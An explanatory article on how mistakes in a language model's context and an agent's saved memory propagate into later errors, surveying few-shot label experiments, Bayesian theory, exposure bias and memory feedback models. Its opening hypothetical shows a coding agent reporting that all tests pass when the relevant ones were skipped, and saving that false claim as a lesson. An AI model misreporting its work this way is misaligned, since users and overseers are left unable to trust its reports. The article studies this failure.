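# Misleading in-context demonstrations and error propagation in agent memory

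## How errors in a model's context can become errors in its output

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on the text already in front of it, which is called its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts everything the model has as input when it produces output as context, including instructions, tool descriptions, worked examples, outside documents, and message history. Error propagation occurs when an error in the context, or in notes the model saved earlier, causes another error later. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, because much of what they read is their own earlier output.

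In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its billing program. The agent changes one function and runs the tests, which report "212 passed, 3 skipped". The three skipped tests, which need a database that is not running, are the only ones that check rounding. The agent writes in its reasoning that all tests pass, tells the user that the fix works, and changes two other parts of the program to rely on the function. When a trial invoice comes out one cent off, the agent looks for the error in those two parts because it has already written that the function is correct. Before finishing, it saves a note for future work that this change fixes rounding errors and that the tests confirm it. A week later, when it has to fix refunds, the agent finds the note and makes the same change there.

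Nobody retrained the model that week, so its weights, the numbers set by training, stayed the same. The mistake passed from one step to the next as text. The test output is a tool result, which is text returned by a program the agent has run. The scratchpad is the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long scratchpad first. The trajectory is the full record of actions, observations and messages on the rounding task. The saved note is in external memory, which is text that an agent stores outside its context and retrieves in later tasks. A note that draws a rule from a trajectory, as this one does, is called a lesson.

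In most experiments on the subject, a turn is one exchange, in which the model produces an answer or an action and gets something back. Software engineers sometimes use the word to mean everything from a user's request to the agent's final message.

If the agent had saved the whole trajectory instead of a note, the trajectory could have served as a demonstration on the refund task. A demonstration is a worked example in the context for the model to follow. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from such examples without any change to the weights. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-Agent* that a demonstration usually pairs an input with the desired output, but for an agent it is a trajectory of instructions, actions and observations.

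### The agent loop

Anthropic's short definition of agents is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. With the reasoning step set apart, it runs like this:

1. The harness, the program around the model, assembles the context from the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the history so far. The model reads all of it.
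2. The model reasons in its scratchpad.
3. The model acts. It either writes a final message, which ends the loop, or calls for a tool, for example a command that runs the tests.
4. The harness runs the command and collects the output. This is the agent's observation.
5. The harness appends the call and its output to the context and goes back to the start.

Codex CLI keeps the old context as an exact prefix of the new one so that the computer running the model can reuse its earlier computation. A wrong sentence therefore stays in the context word for word, and the model reads it again at every later call. Whether the model's scratchpad, where it writes its reasoning, also stays depends on the system. Codex CLI sends the reasoning back with the next request after a tool call. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied reasoning models whose earlier scratchpads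 are dropped from the history, leaving only the answers.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic says that its own coding agent keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs during compaction and discards redundant tool outputs. This policy is sensible, but it could do harm in the billing case, because summaries tend to drop details like the line about three skipped tests and keep conclusions like "the fix works".

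Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the loop into equations. An agent cannot see the true state of its environment, so it maintains a belief state bₜ, its working picture of the task at step t. From bₜ and the goal it forms a plan and then an action aₜ. The environment returns feedback rₜ and a new observation oₜ₊₁, and two updates follow, with M and B standing for the update rules:

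mₜ₊₁ = M(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

bₜ₊₁ = B(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here m is the external memory. In the billing case, the observation was accurate but the second update introduced an error, so every later plan started from a false bₜ₊₁. The same equation also allows recovery, because each new observation enters the update. A failed rounding test, for example, could have overturned the belief at any time. How often agents recover from such errors has to be measured experimentally.

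### Why experiments with worked examples bear on agents

Much of the older evidence on errors in context comes from few-shot prompting, in which a person puts a few demonstrations before a question. This evidence is relevant to an agent repairing software because the agent's memory also reaches the model through its context.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe a common design in which memory stores pairs (q, e), where q is a past task and e is what the agent did to carry it out. For a new task, the agent retrieves the K pairs with the most similar tasks and places them in the context as demonstrations. It then carries out the task, and the result may be added to memory as a new pair. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a finer-grained version, in which the agent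 retrieves whole past runs when it plans and short segments of those runs at each later step.

A past run retrieved from an agent's memory is much like a few-shot example, because both show the model a task and a response to it before a new task. If false few-shot examples make a model more likely to give false answers, false memories plausibly do the same.

The inference from these experiments to agent memory has gaps, however. An experimenter chooses how many examples are false, while an agent's own mistakes accumulate in its memory, and retrieval by similarity favours the errors closest to the current task. An agent may also get feedback that exposes a bad example, which a model answering a single question does not. Memories are not always examples, either. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stored trajectories from corrected ones and from general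 rules drawn from many runs (the rewriting step is called consolidation). A model may imitate a raw trajectory as it would an example, but the billing agent's note reads more like a statement of fact.

### Four causes of decline

Suppose that after several hundred steps, the billing agent begins to fail at things it did easily at the start. An observer sees only a falling success rate, which could have at least four causes that require different fixes.

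A model may make errors simply because its context has grown too long. To test the effect of length alone, experimenters add text that carries no information and leave the evidence intact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) does this first with whitespace, then with masking, which stops the model from attending to the added tokens although they still take up positions. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking leaves long positional gaps that never occur in training, so the resulting drop in performance can't be attributed to length. Liu's alternative is unmasked, neutral filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

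Length is hard to isolate for a reason that Liu sets out in a formula. A model weighs the tokens in its context by a mechanism called attention, and the share that goes to the evidence it needs is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s is the attention score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Each added token enlarges the sum, so length by itself can thin out the evidence. But a few close lookalikes with high scores may add more to the sum than a thousand unrelated words. Anyone who lengthens a context with ordinary text changes both things at once.

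A second possible cause is irrelevant text, such as an old conversation about the office printer that has stayed in the billing agent's history. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) present each problem in four ways: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage tailored to the problem that doesn't help solve it. Comparing the hard negative with the random texts shows whether misleading material does more damage than irrelevant material. The comparison between the random texts and the problem alone is harder to interpret, because adding random text also makes the input longer. Separating the effect of irrelevance from that of length requires neutral filler of the same size.

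An error can also come from a false statement that the model takes as information. In that case, the model's reasoning may be sound and only the premise wrong. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) gives an example from agents that fill in expense forms. Early tool results describe a state of the form that later steps have changed, and an agent with the full history may use the old values. To test for this cause, an experiment keeps the length and format of the text fixed and changes only whether the statement is true, or whether it conflicts with the evidence. Liu, for example, compares statements that give a rival value for the item in question with statements of the same form about other items.

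Sinha and colleagues have models keep a running total by looking up a number in a list at each turn and adding it. They score each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the true total is 50, the history wrongly shows 40, and the next number is 7. An answer of 47 counts as correct because the model added 7 to the total in its history, while an answer of 45 counts as a new mistake.

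New mistakes of that sort point to the remaining cause, imitation. A model that continues text in the most likely way may continue a record full of errors with more errors. This is called self-conditioning when the errors are the model's own. One sign of it would be an error rate that rises with the share of errors in the history while length stays constant. Another would be new answers that resemble the earlier wrong ones. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measure resemblance with a puzzle in which the player must make 24 out of four numbers. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the distance between two trees is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. They test whether answers that a model writes after reading a wrong draft are closer to that draft than answers it writes from scratch.

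Even so, the effects of imitation and false information are difficult to distinguish. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) has a model number its answers, and at one point raises the number in the model's history by ten. A model that continues from the wrong number might be treating it as correct, applying a "previous plus one" rule, or continuing a pattern. Serval does not determine which explanation is correct, and notes that the task required the model to carry the number forward.

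*Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* describes four kinds of failure, using practitioners' labels: poisoning (an error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it), distraction (the context grows so long that the model relies on it too much), confusion (unnecessary material affects the answer) and clash (parts of the context contradict each other). These labels help describe a failure but do little to explain it. "Distraction", for example, covers both the length of a history and the model's habit of repeating what is in it, which the experiments try to separate.

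### The clean-history control

The most useful comparison for studying error propagation is with a clean-history control, a run of the same length in which the experimenter has corrected or removed the earlier errors. Comparing an agent's good runs with its bad ones is inadequate, as *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) explains. Harder tasks produce more errors along the way and more failures at the end, so the two would be correlated even if the errors did no further harm.

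Sinha and colleagues give the control its plainest form. They write the model's earlier answers themselves and show them to the model as its own history. (A message of this kind is a planted turn.) They can then set the share of wrong answers at any level, including zero. Let A(t, e) be the accuracy at turn t when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong, and let A(1) be the accuracy at the first turn, before there is any history. Then

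A(1) − A(t, 0) is the loss that comes with a longer context, and

A(t, 0) − A(t, e) is the further loss that comes with the errors.

The second difference is harder to interpret because a clean history is also a long series of correct demonstrations, so part of the gap may come from losing those demonstrations rather than from the errors themselves. Wang and colleagues use a neutral comparison instead. They stop an agent partway through a task and let it continue from the same point under different histories, with the environment in the same state and the same number of actions left. They add one to three failed actions with their error messages to one history, and the same number of neutral turns, matched for length in tokens, to another.

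Correcting errors in place is also safer than deleting them. When Wang and colleagues delete failed turns, the history becomes shorter as well as cleaner, as they acknowledge. Mehta and Datta (2026) face the same difficulty in *Plans Fade Fast*, which studies whether agents still depend on their early plans. Removing an exchange changes the history's length, the position of every later token and the coherence of the conversation.

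Xiong and colleagues apply a version of this control to external memory. They let an agent retrieve the same past tasks as before, but replace what the agent did on them with the correct solution. The difference in performance between the two memories measures the harm caused by errors in the stored solutions.

### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on error propagation, and they support different conclusions. Theoretical work starts from assumptions about how models learn to predict text and derives how they should respond to errors in their context. It can show that models should repeat mistakes under those assumptions, and how quickly the mistakes would add up. It can't show whether a given model meets the assumptions.

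Controlled experiments change one part of the context (an example, an earlier answer, a line of reasoning, or a tool result) and keep the rest the same, so they provide the best evidence about cause. But the errors are usually artificial, and may be cruder or more frequent than the ones a model makes by itself. Tasks simple enough to control, such as adding numbers, also leave out most of what an agent does.

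Experiments that follow an agent's memory over many tasks come closer to real use, since the agent produces and stores its own errors. They can show whether errors become rarer or accumulate. But one wrong entry changes what the agent does next, which changes what it stores and later retrieves. This makes it hard to tell what caused a decline in performance without an error-free version of the memory for comparison.

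Observations of deployed agents show that these failures happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes how common they are. But these observations almost never include a run of the same task with an error-free history, so the difficulty of the task could explain both the earlier and the later errors.

Testing a remedy can show whether it helps, but it provides less evidence about why. If an agent performs better after its harness clears old messages, the improvement alone doesn't show what had hurt performance, because clearing the messages shortens the context and removes irrelevant text, false statements and bad examples all at once.

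## Why a text predictor might repeat mistakes, and how mistakes add up

A language model learns to predict text from writers who vary widely in reliability. An answer key and a failed exam can have the same questions in the same layout, so the best prediction of the next answer depends on which of the two the text comes from. A good predictor therefore infers what kind of source wrote the text so far and continues as that source would, which means adding more mistakes if the text is already full of them.

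### Inferring the source from the context

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that a hidden "concept" lies behind each training document, such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography (name, nationality, occupation). Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model infers that the text pairs names with nationalities, and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

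p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the concept that fits them best. Xie and colleagues prove this for artificial documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators whose unseen state changes from token to token. They also assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept belongs to that distribution and differs enough from the other concepts in it.

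To apply the theory to mistakes, we also have to treat the writer's reliability as part of the concept. Suppose 99 in 100 documents of some type come from a reliable source that gets 2% of answers wrong, and the rest come from an unreliable source that gets 60% wrong. The unreliable source is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 times as likely to get an answer wrong, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the document came from that source by 30.

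| Wrong examples seen | Odds, unreliable to reliable | Probability of unreliable source | Predicted rate of error in the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 30 to 99 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 900 to 99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 27,000 to 99 | 0.996 | 0.60 |

Each correct answer shifts the odds back toward the reliable source, but only by a factor of 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.45, so it takes about four correct answers to cancel one wrong one. Over a long record, the unreliable source becomes the more likely of the two if more than about 21% of the answers are wrong.

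Some evidence suggests that models track the reliability of a source. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Alpaca, a small chat model. From the question alone, the classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on true answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training results come from changing the weights, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model does with false text in its context. More direct evidence comes from *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), which reports that models predict the last digit of an answer more accurately after correct earlier digits than after wrong ones, although the last digit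 doesn't depend on the others.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the effect of n examples of the same kind:

p(next) = Σ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ρₘ / Σ Pₘⁿρₘ

Here ρₘ is the prior probability of source m, and Pₘ is the probability that this source produces such an example. With two wrong answers and the numbers above, the formula again gives 0.54. To fit the formula to real models, Arora and colleagues multiply n by a coefficient that represents how much a model learns from each example.

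They tested the formula on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It fitted about as well as three curves with no Bayesian reasoning behind them, so they do not claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners. They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests and refuse harmful ones, lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. If training for carefulness works the same way, it delays the imitation of errors without preventing it. In the example above, making the unreliable source a hundred times rarer would offset fewer than two wrong answers.

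*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found that language models add up evidence more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. In the paper's equation, the logarithm of the odds after N examples is b + γN^(1−α), where b reflects the prior, γ the strength of each example and α the discount. The tenth example therefore counts for less than the first, but behaviour can still switch suddenly once the odds pass even. The equation closely predicted held-out results on five sets of questions about personality and beliefs, and also described a task with systematically swapped labels. However, every example in these contexts pointed the same way, whereas an agent's history mixes right and wrong steps.

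By this explanation, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and uncertainty about the task that only more context can reduce. Better training reduces the distance, so in the example it would bring a model closer to an error rate of 0.54 after two wrong answers.

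This account explains why errors cluster in some runs, but it doesn't by itself explain a rising average error rate, which Sinha and colleagues observed in their running-sum task. When the ideal predictor samples its own answers and reads them back, a few runs start badly and get much worse, while the others get slightly better, and the error rate averaged over all runs stays just under 3% at every step. The average might rise, for instance, if the model makes mistakes from lack of skill more often than its own predictions imply. Real models may also depart from the ideal. The steady average is a case of the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it.

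### The horizon formula and LeCun's argument

A simpler calculation ignores the context altogether. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever came before, and that one error ruins the task. Then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. Setting pᴴ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon, the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

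H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.999 gives 693. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this, since an improvement that hardly shows on a short test can make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long. But the horizon is much shorter for users who need a higher success rate. At p = 0.99 and s = 0.9, it is only about 10 steps.

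Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same algebra in 2023 to argue that models of this kind have no future. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At e = 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. Training can reduce e but not eliminate it. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

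Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether its assumptions hold for real systems. The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and that nothing ever repairs them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Both assumptions are doubtful. Errors that cause more errors make long runs worse than the formula implies, while repair makes them better.

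*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple version of the first effect. If every earlier error adds a fixed amount to the present risk, the error rate at step t is roughly

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the rate at step 70 is almost 4%. The paper offers this only as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit c to data.

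This effect makes no difference to pᵗ if p is the accuracy after a clean history, because pᵗ counts only runs without any errors. It matters only if the agent could otherwise have recovered from its first error. If an agent introduces an error with probability 0.01 at each step and, while one is present, repairs it with probability 0.20, then in the long run it spends 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of its steps in error. If the wrong text in the context makes the agent slower to notice the problem, and the chance of repair drops to 0.02, that share rises to a third. Without any repair, the chance that an error is present after 500 steps is over 99%.

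Some theoretical work uses definitions that rule out repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and the correct one in a way that later tokens can never reduce. This measure suits tasks in which every token must match, but not coding tasks, where an agent can write a bug, run a test, fix the bug and still finish the task.

A constant error rate can also be too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy given the text before them and that success depends on a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators:

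P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that puts key tokens at about 9% of natural text. If a 1,000-token answer has a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, its chance of being correct is about 40%, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 if every token has a 1% error rate. But if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly. The gentler decline they predict requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the total number of tokens, which they assume but have not measured. Long agent tasks may not fit that assumption, since each new tool call can add another decision that matters.

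Success rates on real tasks don't show which of these effects is larger. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, at first found that a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far) explained how agents' success falls with task length. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't rule out accumulating errors. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure at each step and half a constant 0.1% risk. The average hazard among runs that are still going falls from 5% at the start to 1.2% after 20 steps, because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

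### Exposure bias

LeCun's argument resembles an older one about machines that learn by imitation. If a driving program is trained only on recordings of a good driver, a method called behaviour cloning, it gets no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so one small mistake can put it in a situation it wasn't trained to handle. Language models have a similar problem, called exposure bias, because they are trained to continue text written by people but in use have to continue their own.

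Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the learner is still in situations the expert would have reached. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it loses all H − t + 1 remaining steps, and the expected total is at most of the order of

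min(H, εH²)

With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task loses about 4.9 steps on average and a 200-step task loses about 18.8, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

The loss grows with the square of H only in the worst case, which depends on how bad a mistake is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) discusses a measure of recoverability: the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that amount is small, the loss grows only in proportion to H for methods that let the learner query the expert about its own mistakes. The paper also proves linear growth for plain behaviour cloning if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the usual one for language models, and uses the same parameters at every step,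 and if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human writers don't, and for variable experts the loss can again grow with the square of H unless mistakes are recoverable.

Measurements on language models are mixed. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens, and measured its errors against a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They describe the accumulated error as growing almost quadratically, but the amount was modest. Choosing the most likely token each time produced 61% more error than a process without accumulation, and random sampling produced 39% more. In the theoretical worst case at 512 tokens, the extra error would be 511 times the total error of a process without accumulation.

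In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model either real Wikipedia text or its own output to continue. The quality scores differed by less than 1%, and the gap did not clearly widen as the opening grew from 20 to 60 tokens. The model wrote fairly good text even when the words of the opening were shuffled. These results show that fluency recovers easily, but they are little evidence that accuracy does, because a model can return to grammatical text and still write as if the rounding tests had passed. Unfamiliar text does not necessarily lead to false text, however, as a commenter argues in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*.

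### Feedback through memory

None of these models covers an agent that saves its work and retrieves it for later tasks. A hypothetical model, with invented numbers, shows how errors might build up there. Let m be the share of wrong records in memory, and suppose that the agent's error rate on a new task is

e = a + b·m

where a is the error rate with a clean memory and b is how strongly wrong records mislead the agent. Take a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. If the agent stores every run, the share of wrong records drifts towards the error rate itself. Setting m = e gives

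e = a / (1 − b) = 0.20

so memory doubles the error rate, which then stops rising. The outcome is sensitive to b, and at b = 0.8 the error rate would settle at 0.50.

Now add a filter that deletes half of the wrong runs and keeps all the correct ones. The share of wrong records becomes

m = 0.5e / (1 − 0.5e)

and substituting this into the first equation gives e ≈ 0.14. A mediocre filter thus removes more than half of the added errors, because each wrong run it deletes also prevents some later ones. A filter that deleted correct runs at the same rate would achieve nothing, since the share of wrong records would stay the same. Whether real filters do this well is a matter for experiments on agents' memories.

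The straight line is probably the model's weakest assumption. If agents respond to wrong records as Bigelow and colleagues' models respond to examples, changing little at first and then switching suddenly, the error rate could settle at either a low or a high level, depending on how many early runs went wrong. A filter might then matter most in the first weeks. The model also treats all records as equally likely to be retrieved, although retrieval by similarity would bring up the faulty rounding fix for the refund task far more often than an unrelated mistake. It also leaves out failed tests and customer complaints, which could expose a wrong record and lead the agent to delete it.

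## Experiments with false few-shot examples

The harm a wrong record does depends on how readily a model follows a bad example. Researchers have measured this since 2022, mostly with classification tasks, in which a model reads a short text and chooses a label for it, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Wrong examples are easy to make for these tasks because the experimenter only has to change the labels. The early results seemed to contradict each other.

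### The dispute over labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with labels drawn at random from the same set. Accuracy fell only a little. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of input text and the answer format, which would make a false example almost as useful as a true one.

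Yoo and colleagues disagreed later the same year in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. They found that correct labels sometimes mattered a lot, depending on factors such as the size of the model and the wording of the prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth* that correct labels made a big difference to classification accuracy even in Min and colleagues' own results for one model, GPT-J.

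*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped every label in its few-shot examples, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answer, while large ones followed the flipped labels. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025), summarising this and related work, puts the threshold for learning such new rules above 66 billion parameters.

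These results are compatible because random and flipped labels are different kinds of false evidence. Some random labels are correct by chance, about half in a two-label task, so the examples support no particular rule and the model can fall back on what it learned in training. Flipped labels all follow the same false rule, so they are strong evidence for it. With more than two labels, the experimenter gives each class the label of another class and keeps that assignment throughout the prompt. For example, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) changes "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment".

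| Labels in the examples | Share correct, two classes | Share correct, four classes | Rule the examples support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | The true one |
| Random | About 50% | About 25% | None |
| Half correct, half permuted | 50% | 50% | Two rules, equally |
| Flipped or permuted | 0% | 0% | A false one |

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that researchers also score these tests in opposite ways. With random labels, they expect the model to still give the ordinary answer. With flipped labels, they expect it to infer the new relationship, so a model that gives the ordinary answer fails. The large models that passed Wei and colleagues' flipped-label test are therefore the ones to worry about when the labels are mistakes.

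An agent's mistakes probably resemble permuted labels more than random ones. An agent that misreads a test report once is likely to misread similar reports in the same way, so its stored runs will repeat the same error. Halawi and colleagues make this point about people, citing an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong method name.

The claim that small models cannot follow flipped labels has held up less well. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* still defends it, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. Two of these models gained almost nothing from correct labels but still lost a lot of accuracy when every label was wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as following the labels. False labels can reduce a model's accuracy by a quarter even if it doesn't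 apply the false rule in most of its answers, and checking only whether the model flipped would miss this loss.

### False labels inside the network

Halawi and colleagues measured how much false examples reduced accuracy, then looked for the cause inside the network. They tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and news topics. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts at each length, from zero to 40 examples, and drew new examples and a new permutation for every prompt. Models often favour one label whatever the text, so the scoring corrected for this. In a two-label task, for example, an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the correct label a higher probability than that label's median across the dataset.

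After 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points for random labels and 12 for half-correct ones. These gaps tended to widen as the number of examples grew. The small difference between random and half-correct labels is roughly as expected, since random labels are right less than half the time when a task has more than two classes.

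Halawi and colleagues tested whether false examples lower GPT-J's score merely by confusing it or because it imitates them. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, they counted how often the model chose the particular wrong label that the permutation assigned. Relative to chance, that rate doubled over 40 examples, so the errors followed the false pattern, as expected if the model was imitating its examples.

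To find where this happens, they used a method called the logit lens. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model normally turns only the last hidden state into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier one:

scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(hₗ)

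Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and W is the matrix the model uses at the end to score every token. The method requires no extra training. If it finds a correct answer in the middle of the network, the model's own output step can already decode that answer, which is better evidence than a separately trained classifier would provide.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. Past a certain depth, it rose with true examples and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this depth the critical layer, and locate it where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it lay between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They call the decline with false examples "overthinking", and tested it by switching off everything after a chosen layer. The results below are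 average accuracies across the 14 datasets.

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J benefits much from turning off its late layers. The gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with its late layers off, GPT-J does 16 points worse after false examples than after true ones, so the late layers can't explain the whole drop.

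Switching off only the attention heads in GPT-J's late layers worked almost as well, at 47.6%. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do the same with categories. In a toy dataset, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then list beet without a label. A false induction head attends to "sport" after each of the other vegetables and raises its probability as the next label.

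They ranked the heads by a score that measures how far attention favours the labels of similar examples. With m possible labels, it is

PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (m − 1)

They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. On average this closed 38.9% of the gap between permuted and correct examples, with little loss when the examples were correct. Zeroing five random heads did almost nothing. The heads were chosen on the toy dataset and tested on the other 14, so the choice is unlikely to have overfitted the test data. When half the labels were correct, zeroing the same heads closed only about 15% of the gap.

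To test whether the model had simply treated the false labels as new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. The middle layers did no better than chance with these labels, but did better than chance with real but wrong labels. So the meaning of the label words affects how the network processes them. However, stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the late layers' errors may have nothing to do with false examples.

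All of these models are old and small by current standards, and none is a reasoning model. The experiments show a mechanism by which a network can copy errors from its context, but they provide little evidence about how large the effect is in 2026 agents.

### Flawed reasoning in worked examples

Examples for mathematics or logic usually include both the reasoning and the answer, so experimenters can corrupt either or both. This research has developed much like the dispute over labels. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites early studies in which wrong answers made no real difference on school mathematics problems and models could reason well even after invalid examples.

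Yang and colleagues showed that the effect of false examples depends on how many there are. They tested open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: school mathematics, questions about dates, and tracking whether a coin still shows heads after several people may have flipped it. In one set of examples, they kept the reasoning and replaced the answer. In another, they kept the answer and corrupted the reasoning, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs or adding 30 days to every date. With four or five examples, neither change had much effect. With 40, either change cut accuracy on the mathematics and date questions by about half.

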